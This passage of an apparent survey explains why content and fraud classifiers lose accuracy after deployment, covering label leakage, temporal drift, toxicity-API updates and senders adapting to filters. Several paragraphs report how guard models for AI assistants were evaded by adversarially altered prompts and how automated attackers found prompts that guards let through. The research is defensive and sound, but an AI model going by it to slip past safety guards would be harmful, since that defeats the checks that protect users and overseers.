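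People still disagree about how the error arose. Walker and Gow argue that it was in the data, not the code, and Gow doubts that it was accidental. The journal investigated and closed the case in 2023 after its reviewers judged that misconduct had not been definitively established. Klein, who edits the journal that published Walker's critiques, considers the investigation inadequate.

The corrected test also has flaws. Changing a fraudulent company's training labels to "not fraud" teaches the model that the company was honest, which could make its later frauds harder to find. Another remaining error can inflate the results. Gow notes that the SEC's release comes about five years after the fraud on average, so a two-year gap between training and testing still lets in many labels that nobody would have had at the time. The labels also cover only the cases the SEC pursued. Gow found no release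 directed at Enron itself, perhaps because it went bankrupt so soon after its fraud came to light.

### Text in company reports

Zavitsanos, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2021), in *Financial misstatement detection*, looked for the same problem in text. They used the section of US annual reports in which managers discuss the year's results. About 1% of their 32,443 reports, which covered 1998 to 2008, contained a misstatement, meaning accounts that were wrong through fraud or error. They trained classifiers on three years of reports and tested them on the next year. If that year had 50 misstated reports, they took the 50 highest-scoring reports and calculated what share were misstated.

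Classifiers that used the words of the reports did much better than those that used financial figures. Zavitsanos and colleagues suspected that the words were identifying companies, so they trained a classifier on only the company's name. It did almost exactly as well as the one that used the full text.

They then changed the training labels to match what people would have known at the time. If a company corrected a misstatement only after the test year, they relabelled the report as correct. This changed almost 40% of the misstatements in the training data. For a test on 2003, only about half of the misstatements from 2002 were already known. The text classifier's results dropped sharply, to about the low level of those based on figures. Leaving a two-year gap before the test year, as Bao and colleagues had done, made the results even worse.

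Some of the original advantage was real. A company that has had to correct its accounts may well be more likely to misstate them again, and the relabelled training data still include such companies. But auditors know about those corrections without a classifier.

A simpler safeguard is to keep each company's reports entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025) did this with Japanese annual reports in *EDINET-Bench*. They used an AI model to identify frauds from the reasons companies gave for amending their reports, and people checked the cases it picked out. The table shows AUC on 224 test reports, 122 of them fraudulent. The first two models were trained on 865 other reports, but the two language models were not.

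| Model | Financial figures | Figures and text |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

With so few reports, the margin of error on each figure is about six points, so the random forest and the better language model may be equally good. Text did help the language models, but not necessarily because they found signs of fraud in it. Some of their explanations cited the good reputation of a company's auditor. The text can also contain names and dates, so a model might draw on information about a scandal from its training data. Sugiura and colleagues tested whether several of the models could identify a company from its financial figures alone. The models almost never could, but they might have done better with the text. More reassuringly, the models did no worse on recent reports, which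 were less likely to be in their training data.

Both language models are now fairly old, but a newer one has trouble with a related task. In *AuditFraudBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged whether passages from company filings were misleading, and most of its errors were missed frauds. It checked for false claims, but most of the misleading passages misled by omission. It also treated frank, self-critical language as a sign of honesty. An omission does not appear in the passage, whereas the medical classifiers that transferred well mostly looked for something a doctor had written down.

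### Guard models and financial rules

Banks that offer AI assistants also need guard models to stop people using the assistants for fraud, which is a different task from spotting scam messages sent to customers. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models in eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media. It extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents. The finance rules cover fraud, insider trading and money laundering, and their sources include the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

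AI models then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with harmless counterparts on the same topic. None of the examples is real traffic, and some of the researchers work for Virtue AI, an AI-security company. The design has one clear advantage over the phishing datasets, because its harmful and harmless examples cover the same subjects and have much the same origin.

The table shows five of the guards. Its last column is calculated from the F1 and recall, assuming half of the finance examples are harmless, and is not in the paper.

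| Guard | Messaging, F1 | Finance, F1 | Finance, recall | Finance, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 90.4 | 86.0% | about 4% |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 77.1% | about 1% |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 76.8 | 85.9 | 75.6% | under 1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 82.8% | about 74% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 60.6% | about 47% |

Different guard models do best in different domains. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B had the highest F1 in finance, law and education, while LLM Guard came first on social media. Meta's Llama Guard 4 beat Llama Guard 2 on messaging but did worse in finance, so a newer version isn't always the better choice for a bank. Three guards, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, caught none of the harmful finance examples, probably because they weren't built to detect financial crime.

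The finance ranking could easily change in real use, because half of the benchmark's examples are harmful. If only 1% of a bank's prompts were harmful, about 17% of Granite Guardian 3B's flags would be correct, compared with about 40% of WildGuard's. WildGuard would miss more harmful prompts but raise far fewer false alarms.

Guards with similar F1 scores also differed greatly in how easily people could evade them. Kang and colleagues took harmful examples that five leading guards had all caught and added text designed to mislead the guards. In finance, 84% of the altered examples got past Granite Guardian 5B, whose F1 had been 85.0, but only 4% got past WildGuard, whose F1 had been 86.5.

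## How quickly does a test score go out of date?

Test scores go out of date at different rates. When researchers trained classifiers on older posts and tested them on later ones, some lost up to 17 points of macro F1. Others lost less than a point, including one tested on posts spread over eight years. Some well-known reports of decay mostly reflect differences in how common hateful posts were in each sample.

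Yin and Zubiaga note that researchers usually assume that training, test and future posts come from the same distribution. This assumption can fail over time in three ways.

### Three kinds of drift

Let x be a text and y its correct label. P(x) is how often each kind of text occurs, P(y) is the share of texts with each label, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct label for a given text x.

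P(x) changes when the mix of topics changes. For example, when a new television contest starts, a forum where people used to argue about football may fill up with posts about the contestants. The definition of abuse stays the same, but many of the posts are now unlike the texts the filter was trained on.

P(y) changes when harmful texts become more or less common. Hateful posts about immigrants might rise from 5% of a platform's posts to 15% after a terrorist attack, without much change in how hateful or harmless posts are written. Precision and F1 then change even if the filter's recall and false-positive rate don't.

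P(y|x) changes when the same words come to deserve a different label. In Britain, "gammon" meant ham before it also became a political insult. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) listed 19 English words that have both a harmless and a derogatory sense, using "karen" and "snowflake" to check their method. The post "what a snowflake" would once have puzzled a moderator, who might now remove it as an insult. A platform can cause the same kind of drift overnight by changing its rules.

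The three kinds overlap. Suppose a certain phrase is equally common in hateful and harmless posts. If half of all posts are hateful, a post with that phrase has a 50% chance of being hateful. If the share of hateful posts falls to 10%, so does that chance. The change in P(y) has also changed P(y|x), although nobody uses the phrase differently.

Developers can detect a change in P(x) without new labels, for instance by training a second classifier to tell last month's posts from the test posts. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the two sets are hard to tell apart. A higher AUC shows that the posts have changed, but not that the filter makes more mistakes on them.

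They can estimate a change in P(y) from the share of posts that the filter flags, as long as its error rates haven't changed. If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of harmful posts, the filter flags a share q = rπ + f(1 − π). Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

If a filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and it flags 13.5% of posts, then 10% of posts are harmful. But the flag rate can also fall because the filter has begun to miss new forms of abuse, and from the same calculation we would wrongly conclude that abuse is becoming rarer.

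In a pure change in P(y|x), the posts look the same and the filter gives the same answers, but some of those answers are now wrong. The only way to detect this is to have someone read a sample of posts and label them by current standards.

### Random and chronological splits

An invented example shows how much drift a random split can hide. Suppose developers collect 100 threats a year from a gaming forum. A new game comes out in 2025, and 60 of that year's threats borrow phrases from it. The developers train on three-quarters of the threats, chosen either at random or by date.

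| Year | Threats | Threats with phrases from the new game | Random split, training / test | Chronological split, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 0 | 75 / 25 | 100 / 0 |
| 2023 | 100 | 0 | 75 / 25 | 100 / 0 |
| 2024 | 100 | 0 | 75 / 25 | 100 / 0 |
| 2025 | 100 | 60 | 75 / 25 | 0 / 100 |

Suppose the filter catches 90% of threats of a kind included in its training set and 30% of any other kind. With the random split, about 45 of the new game's threats land in the training set, so the filter's recall on the test is 90%. With the chronological split, none do, so it catches 36 of the 40 familiar threats and 18 of the 60 new ones, a recall of 54%.

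A filter deployed in 2026 will also have to classify phrases that appeared after its training data ended, so the chronological test is closer to real use. But the test covers only the first year after training, and that year may be unusual, since a new game as popular as this one might not come out every year.

### Five datasets, split both ways

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison on five collections of posts in four languages. For the chronological split, the researchers sorted abusive and harmless posts separately by date, then took the earliest 70% of each for training and the latest 15% for testing. This kept the share of abusive posts the same in every set, so a change in P(y) can't explain the losses. The table shows macro F1 averaged over five training runs, for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the English tweets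 and for BERT on the other collections.

| Posts | Period | Random split | Chronological split | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's English tweets | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Spanish tweets with various kinds of hate | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Chinese posts about gender | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
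| Founta's English tweets | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

The small loss on Founta's tweets is weak evidence of how long a score lasts, because ten days leave almost no time for drift. The Chinese result is more informative. Jin and colleagues suggest that BERT did well there because the posts came from searches for general terms such as "feminism", which kept the topics much the same. A simpler model that only counted words still lost 4.5 points on these posts, so the loss depends on the classifier as well as the data.

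The large loss on Waseem and Hovy's tweets came mainly from one television programme, the Australian cooking contest *My Kitchen Rules*. They had used it as a search term, and abuse of its contestants was concentrated in the later tweets. Classifiers trained on data without the contestants' names often labelled these tweets harmless. A version of RoBERTa with extra training on 11 hate-speech datasets lost less overall, 12.9 points, but its recall for abusive tweets still fell from 84% to 40%.

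The later tweets don't seem to have been harder. Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a general language model they hadn't trained on these tweets. It scored seven points higher on the later tweets than on the random sample, perhaps because the later ones contained more swearing. But time may not explain the whole loss, because two people wrote most of the hateful tweets, and splitting the tweets by date may also have split them by author.

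Comparing vocabularies would have given the developers only a rough warning. Jin and colleagues divided the number of words that the training and test sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. When they switched from a random to a chronological split, this overlap fell from 0.28 to 0.22 for Waseem and Hovy's tweets and from 0.24 to 0.21 for the Chinese posts. The overlap fell about half as much for the Chinese posts as for the tweets, but BERT's score fell less than a twentieth as much.

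### Falling scores and falling base rates

In *Time of Your Hate* (2020), Florio, Basile and colleagues tested classifiers for a service that monitored hate against immigrants on Italian Twitter. They trained AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, on 11,009 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested it on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Its F1 for hateful tweets fell from 0.557 to 0.330 over those six months.

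Researchers, including Franzese and colleagues, often cite this result as evidence that hate-speech classifiers decay quickly, but the share of hateful tweets in the samples also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%. The table adds a false-positive rate calculated from the published precision, recall and share of hateful tweets.

| | September 2018 | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets in the sample | 32.5% | 8.6% |
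| Precision | 0.600 | 0.218 |
| Recall | 0.535 | 0.707 |
| False-positive rate | about 17% | about 24% |
| F1 for hateful tweets | 0.557 | 0.330 |

If recall and the false-positive rate had stayed at their September values, the lower share of hateful tweets would have reduced F1 to about 0.32, slightly below the actual February figure. AlBERTo flagged a larger share of both hateful and harmless tweets in February, but there is no sign in the figures that it had become worse at telling them apart.

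It isn't clear why hate became rarer in the samples. Florio and colleagues suggest that the later tweets differed from the examples in the labelling instructions, which may have made the labels inconsistent. In that case, some of the apparent change in P(y) came from the labelling rather than from what people posted.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem. It tested 20 language models on classifying Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset as respectful or toxic, and scored each year from 2017 to 2022 separately. GPT-4o had the best overall result, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The paper attributes such falls to changing language and suggests that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham.

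The published scores imply that about half the posts from 2017 were hateful, compared with about 30% in 2022, and that GPT-4o caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both years. Its false-positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%, which could easily be chance, because the 2017 sample seems to contain only about 60 harmless posts. Even if GPT-4o's detection and false-positive rates had stayed the same, F1 would have fallen to about 0.64, so the smaller share of hateful posts explains roughly three-quarters of the drop. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, later than any of the posts, so the test doesn't show how well a model classifies posts with language that appeared after its training.

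Di Bonaventura and colleagues' other experiment avoids the base-rate problem. They used 341 pairs of sentences that differed in one word. One sentence had a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", and the other had an older expression with the same meaning, so the correct label was the same for both. Six of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, in 2.9%. Some of these changes may not be due to the new words, since replacing one ordinary word with another can also change a model's answer.

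The study also compared the models' ranking on the yearly Reddit posts with their rankings on four fixed benchmarks, including HateCheck. The correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. All the 90% confidence intervals include zero, so there is no good evidence that models with better benchmark scores did worse on the Reddit posts. But none of the intervals extends above 0.24, so the benchmarks were at best a weak guide to how the models ranked on those posts. This mismatch may not be due to time, because the Reddit posts also come from a different community and follow different labelling rules.

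### When the measuring tool changes

Researchers who study toxic language often use a commercial classifier in place of human labels. If the company retrains the classifier, the same texts can produce different results. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old texts with Perspective, one such classifier.

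RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 text openings used to test whether language models continue them in toxic language. Its creators scored the openings with the toxicity classifier Perspective before September 2020, and 21,744 counted as toxic. In February 2023, Perspective rated only 11,676 of them toxic, a fall of 46%. Somebody who compared a new collection with the published figure could therefore have reported a large drop in toxicity that came entirely from the update to Perspective.

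The updates also changed rankings. HELM, a regularly updated benchmark, had used Perspective to score the output of 37 language models, adding models at different times. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored output in April 2023, when the benchmark had been running for only about six months. The share of outputs rated toxic, which was the main measure, changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

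Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the largest changes, and Jigsaw had said it could not notify users of every update. They recommend that companies number their versions and that researchers publish the texts, their scores and the date of scoring. They also suggest that benchmark organisers keep a small fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the organisers should rescore the older models too.

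Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will run until December 31, 2026, and that the company won't directly help users move to another service. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29.

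After the closure, nobody will be able to run Perspective on old or new texts. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study how it rated those texts, but not how it would have rated next year's language. The HateCheck results from December 2020 cover one version of Perspective, which nobody will be able to test again.

### Telling drift from overfitting

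Suppose an old classifier scored 90 on its public test set but scores 80 on newly collected posts. Drift or overfitting could explain the drop, or the new posts may be harder. To distinguish these causes, developers can build a new classifier in the same way, with the same amount of recent data, but without using the old test set for tuning. They then test both classifiers on both sets of posts. The invented scores below show what to expect if each cause acted alone.

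| Cause | Old classifier, old posts | Old classifier, new posts | New classifier, old posts | New classifier, new posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the old test set | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drift | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Harder new posts | 90 | 80 | 90 | 80 |

With overfitting, only the old classifier's score on the old test set is unusually high. With drift, each classifier does better on posts from its own period. If the new posts are harder, both classifiers do worse on them. Real results are likely to mix these patterns. The comparison works only if the old and new posts have similar shares of harmful texts or the score doesn't depend on that share.

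Florio and colleagues provide half of such a comparison. They tested the old AlBERTo on the same monthly samples as an updated version, which they retrained each month on all the labelled tweets since September 2018. The updated version's macro F1 was only 0.5 points higher in October, when it had 1,991 training tweets, but 9.2 points higher in February, when it had nearly 10,000. Neither the base rate nor harder posts can explain the gap, because both versions classified the same tweets. The amount of training data cannot explain it either, because the old version had slightly more.

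The February gap is consistent with drift but may overstate its effect. The older training tweets stopped at 140 characters, while the monthly samples contained full-length tweets, so the updated version also benefited from training on the format it was tested on. It also flagged fewer tweets, which helps F1 when hate is rare. In February, its false-positive rate was about 9%, compared with 24% for the old version, but its recall was 54%, compared with 71%.

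Adding the 11,009 older tweets to the updated version's training set raised its macro F1 by 1.5 points in October but lowered it by 1 to 2.4 points in each later month. Florio and colleagues recommend training AlBERTo on tweets no more than about six months older than those it classifies.

A comparison of old and new classifiers can mislead if the test labels are out of date. Developers can check this by asking current moderators to relabel a sample of the old test posts without seeing the original labels. If the moderators disagree with the original labels much more often than with each other, the standards have probably changed. The old classifier's high score then partly reflects agreement with rules that the platform no longer applies.

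## What changes when people respond to the filter?

When senders learn to get past a filter, its score on a fixed test set stays the same, but its recall in use can fall almost to zero. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) simulated this with a filter that caught about 80% of spam. After the simulated spammers changed their messages to evade the filter, it caught between 0 and 15%.

In adversarial adaptation, unlike drift, people look for the filter's errors and send more of the messages it gets wrong. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods designed for drift account for changes in the data over time, but not for changes made in response to the classifier.

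### Why the average stops being a guide

Suppose 90% of the threats in a test set are of a common kind and 10% are of a rarer kind. A filter catches 99% of the common kind and 9% of the rarer kind, so its recall on the test is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 9% = 90%. If drift doubled the share of the rarer kind, recall would fall to 81%. If every sender switched to the rarer kind, recall would fall to 9%.

The test average weights each kind of threat by how common it was when researchers collected the data, but senders can change how common each kind is. A recall of 90% on the test therefore sets no useful lower limit on recall in use. How far recall falls depends on how bad the filter's weak spots are and how hard it is for senders to exploit them, which the test average doesn't measure.

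To imitate ordinary drift, Dalvi and colleagues trained filters on one collection of emails and tested them on another. The results were only marginally worse than when they trained on the second collection. But the same kind of filter lost most or all of its recall when spammers responded to it.

### Spam filtering as a game

In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, a spammer gains something when a message gets through and pays a cost for each change to it. The game has three moves:

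1. The developers train an ordinary filter on unaltered messages.
2. For each message that the filter would flag, the spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that would get it through, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain.
3. The developers work out which messages a spammer would have altered, and how, and build a new filter that looks for the altered versions.

The simulation used 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails, with three sets of rules for what a spammer could change and the penalty for each change.

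| Spammers' response | Spam missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the new filter (of 481) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | |
| First set of rules | 481 | 93 |
| Second set of rules | 477 | 94 |
| Third set of rules | 408 | 164 |

Even when it missed every spam email, the ordinary filter was still 83% accurate, a fall of only 13 points.

The new filter did well partly because the simulation gave each side full knowledge of the other's costs, and the spammers behaved exactly as the developers expected. The paper's formulas make the filter treat an unaltered message as probably legitimate if a spammer could easily have altered it. This reduced false alarms in the simulation, but it would be a mistake if many real spammers never adapted.

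*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar game for a wider range of decisions, such as school admissions. The decision-maker publishes a classifier, and each person can then change their features, which lowers their payoff. Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected person will make a change that gets them accepted if it lowers their payoff by less than 2. The decision-maker aims to classify people correctly according to their original features.

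Hardt and colleagues tried this on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They estimated what a spammer would lose by making each change to a review. A review that exists to advertise a phone number, for example, is worth little without it. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming, and even when they deliberately gave it inaccurate estimates.

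*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) began by reproducing this experimental setting. A classifier that ignored gaming was 81% accurate when nobody responded and about 54% accurate when people did, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that correctly anticipated the response was about 80% accurate. Developers could therefore recover almost all of the lost accuracy if they knew how hard it was for people to make changes.

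Developers are not guaranteed to recover so much. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for some types of cost, even getting close to the best possible classifier is computationally intractable. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that a class of classifiers that is learnable from examples when people don't respond can become unlearnable when they do, even if the costs are very simple. These are worst cases and may not describe any particular spam filter.

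### Moving the threshold

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter flags every message that scores above 0.5, which catches 900 of the harmful messages but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Of the 900 caught, 300 score between 0.5 and 0.6. If senders find out how to lower a message's score by 0.1, those 300 get through.

The platform can respond by lowering the threshold to 0.4. The 300 messages then can't score low enough to pass, but the filter also flags harmless messages that score between 0.4 and 0.5. If 1% of the 99,000 harmless messages fall in that range, the change adds 990 false alarms.

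| | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before senders respond | 900 | 4,950 | 90% | 15% |
| After they respond, threshold 0.5 | 600 | 4,950 | 60% | 11% |
| After they respond, threshold 0.4 | 900 | 5,940 | 90% | 13% |

The platform's usual statistics would barely show the first change. Accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, although the filter now misses 400 harmful messages instead of 100. The share of messages flagged drops from 5.85% to 5.55%. Anyone using that share to estimate how common harmful messages are would wrongly conclude that they had fallen from 1% of traffic to about 0.65%.

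Shifting the threshold can be the best available defence. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) considers classifiers that add up weighted features, and people who find it worthwhile to change their scores only by a limited amount. Under its assumptions about the effort this takes, shifting the threshold of the best such classifier for people who don't respond gives the best one for people who do.

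In Hardt and colleagues' model, the shift would not reduce accuracy, because everyone responds to the filter. Someone whose harmless message scored 0.45 would lower the score to 0.35 and get through. The example has 990 extra false alarms because most people who write harmless messages don't know how the filter scores them and aren't trying to get past it.

Even if people who deserve a favourable decision did adapt to the filter, they would be making up for a problem that other people caused. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term "individual burden" for the effort or expense such a person needs to get that decision. A platform that reports only accuracy after everyone has responded would leave this burden out.

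### Filters that change their own future data

Game models need a description of what each side wants. Performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, does not, and it covers any model whose use changes the data it is later applied to. The data could change because people evade the filter, or because users post less after it wrongly removes something they wrote.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the theory. Let θ stand for a filter's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of texts and labels that results from using it. The filter's risk, its average loss on a given distribution, then matters on the data that it brings about itself:

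PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

If developers test the new filter on messages that they collected while an older filter φ was in use, this splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

A test on existing messages estimates the first part. It cannot measure the part in square brackets, which is the effect of people's response to the new filter. In the threshold example, if risk is the share of harmful messages missed, the first part is 10% and the second is 30 percentage points.

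The usual response to changing data is to retrain repeatedly on recent examples. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a condition under which this process converges. Let ε measure how much the data change when the settings change, β how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from a unique stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, at most about 3% of the original distance remains after five rounds.

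At the resting point, where retraining no longer changes the filter, it is the best filter for the data it produces. Such a filter is called performatively stable. It need not be a good filter, because another might make fewer errors once people had responded to it. The developers can't tell this from their own data, which show only how people respond to the filter in use.

A good filter can also be unstable, as in the threshold example. With the threshold at 0.4, the 300 senders can't get through, so they have no reason to alter their messages, which go back to scoring between 0.5 and 0.6. The developers now see 990 harmless messages between 0.4 and 0.5 and hardly any harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 0.5 looks safe based on this data, but the 300 senders would then start adapting again. If missing a harmful message is more than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, 0.4 is the better of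 the two thresholds, even though 0.5 will keep looking better on recent data.

Dalvi and colleagues saw such a cycle when they ran their game for many rounds. The two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's results alternated between two levels. A trick that worked in one round failed in the next, so spammers abandoned it. The retrained filter then lost its defence against that trick, and it worked again.

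The convergence theorem applies less well to determined evaders than to most other users. It assumes that the same filter always produces the same data, but people who have learned to get past a filter still know how after its owners reinstall an earlier version. Its condition on the loss also fails for large neural networks. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the aim of finding an equilibrium and argues that institutions should stay continuously involved with the systems they use. For filters that face evasion, the objection seems right in practice, although the theory still helps show what a test on old data leaves out.

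### Evidence from real senders

The figures so far come from simulations in which every evader responds perfectly. Real people adapt less completely, but they can adapt quickly and in large numbers.

Instagram once banned 17 terms that people used to find and share posts promoting eating disorders. Users then came up with more than 250 new terms, according to research described in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Global Health & Human Rights*. Posts with the new terms had 15% more comments and 30% more likes than posts with the original ones. A filter that looked for the 17 banned terms would still have scored perfectly on a test set of posts that contained them.

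*Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's own account of the research, adds that posts with the new terms mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community of people with eating disorders. Its full title says that banning words makes things worse. That is harder to establish, because the people who took up the new terms may already have been the most committed members, and these comparisons don't count anyone who gave up or never found the posts.

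Spam has the longest record of this kind of adaptation. Wang, Irani and Pu's *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* analysed 5.1 million spam emails from 1998 to 2013 and describes continual change in an arms race between spammers and filter developers. Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* ran 169,274 spam emails from a five-year period through the tests of SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, and looked for patterns in how spammers used each technique over time, including extinction and co-existence. If some techniques survive for years alongside filters that can detect them, developers shouldn't drop old examples from the training data just because they are old. For ordinary drift, by contrast, Florio and colleagues found that adding older tweets usually made a hate-speech classifier slightly worse.

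Defences for AI systems have the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

### Retraining, layers and cost

Developers can look for a filter's new failures before evaders find them, then retrain the filter on those failures. The research group ZJU-Safety did this with DARWIN-Guard, which starts from the 8B version of Qwen3Guard. An automated attacker searches for harmful prompts that the current version of the filter lets through, and these become training examples. The group also trains the filter on harmless prompts rewritten in similar styles, so that it doesn't just learn to flag the style.

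Retraining raised the guard's average recall on 12 public sets of harmful prompts from 85.9% to 91.6%, so it missed about 40% fewer prompts. The gain was nearly 11 points on one set of jailbreaks but less than two on HarmBench, where the original guard already caught 98%. Both versions allowed 100% of the prompts in 11 harmless sets.

These are the developers' own figures, and they are weak evidence about adaptation because the test prompts don't change in response to the retrained guard. A better test would set a new attacker against the retrained guard and record how much effort it took to find new failures. The result on harmless prompts is also weak evidence. Most of the harmless sets consist of exam questions, general knowledge and news, which the original guard never flagged either, so they can't show whether the retrained guard wrongly flags more harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

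Retraining also always comes after the failure, whether an automated attacker or a real one found it. Sangfor's guards, for example, did badly on new types of attack until they were updated. How much harm gets through depends on how quickly developers notice a new type and update the classifier.

A second response is to add checks on different things, such as the text, the account's history and the pattern of sending. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the costs of separate changes add up. Suppose getting a message through is worth 20 to a spammer, and that it costs 12 to get past a text filter and 15 to get past a check on the account. Getting past either one alone would be worthwhile, but getting past both costs 27, so the spammer gives up. This works only if the spammer has to make a different change to get past each check.

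More checks also mean more false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 5% of harmless messages, and the platform blocks anything that either one flags, it will block nearly 10% of harmless messages. The platform could raise both thresholds to compensate, but each check would then be easier to get past.

A third response is to raise the sender's costs directly, for example by limiting how many messages a new account can send. The spammer then needs more accounts to make the same profit. Such limits don't depend on recognising harmful text, so rewording a message doesn't weaken them. However, they burden honest newcomers, as the lower threshold does.

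Platforms can also give people less reason to evade the filter by inventing new terms. The Georgia Tech team suggested that Instagram leave the terms searchable but show links to organisations that offer help, or suggest terms related to recovery. This might work for posts by people who are themselves at risk, but it would do nothing against scammers.

### Who gains from a public test set?

Publishing a test set lets outsiders find errors in it and in the classifiers tested on it. Arango and colleagues needed the tweets and the code to show that two hate-speech detectors had inflated scores. But people trying to evade a classifier can read the same examples and learn what the developers count as harmful and, perhaps more usefully, what they haven't thought to test.

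Company reports show how writers can respond to a published standard. In 2011, researchers published a list of words that count as negative in financial writing, and investors' programs now widely use it to score company reports. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies with more machine readers reduced the negative tone that such programs measure. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* explains that these companies cut the listed words relative to negative words not on the list.

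According to Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use*, every 100 words of the average filing contained 1.63 of the listed words and about four others that an older psychological dictionary counts as negative. So companies had plenty of alternatives, although some of the older dictionary's words, such as "liability", aren't really negative in a financial report.

The experiment shows that people respond to a published standard, but a word list reveals much more than a test set. Anyone who has the list can calculate a report's score exactly. A test set contains examples and labels but doesn't disclose the filter's weights or threshold, and two filters with the same test score can make quite different errors.

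Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. On a platform where senders can see whether a post stays up, they can learn more from the filter's decisions than from a test set, so publishing the test set there probably helps defenders more than evaders.

It is less clear whether a bank that screens messages silently should publish a detailed test set, since senders get little feedback and could learn something new from it. The bank could still publish its definitions, older cases and its method of collecting examples, while holding back its threshold and any recent failures it hasn't yet fixed.

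## Which tests give a figure that holds after deployment?

Only an audit of live traffic measures the whole deployment gap, because the other tests leave out people's response to the filter. But the audit can't start until the filter is running, and someone has to keep reading messages. Developers can run most of the other tests before launch, and each covers part of the gap.

| Practice | What it measures or prevents | Main cost | What it misses |
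|---|---|---|---|
| Removing near-duplicates | Leakage | Computing time, some checking by hand | Every other cause |
| Hidden or regularly replaced test set | Leakage, adaptive overfitting, some drift if replaced | New labels | Other sources, response to a new filter |
| Limits on submissions and feedback | Adaptive overfitting | Slower development | Every other cause |
| Whole-source split | Shortcuts, distribution shift between known sources | Records of sources, repeated training | Sources unlike any in the collection |
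| Chronological split | Drift | Dates, less recent training data | Later changes, response to a new filter |
| External validation | Shortcuts and distribution shift at one new site | Access to private data, new labels | Other sites, later changes |
| Dynamic benchmark | Weaknesses that evaders could use | Trained writers, special software | How common those weaknesses are in traffic |
| Audit of live traffic | The whole gap | Continual reading | The causes of the gap |

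### Protecting the test set

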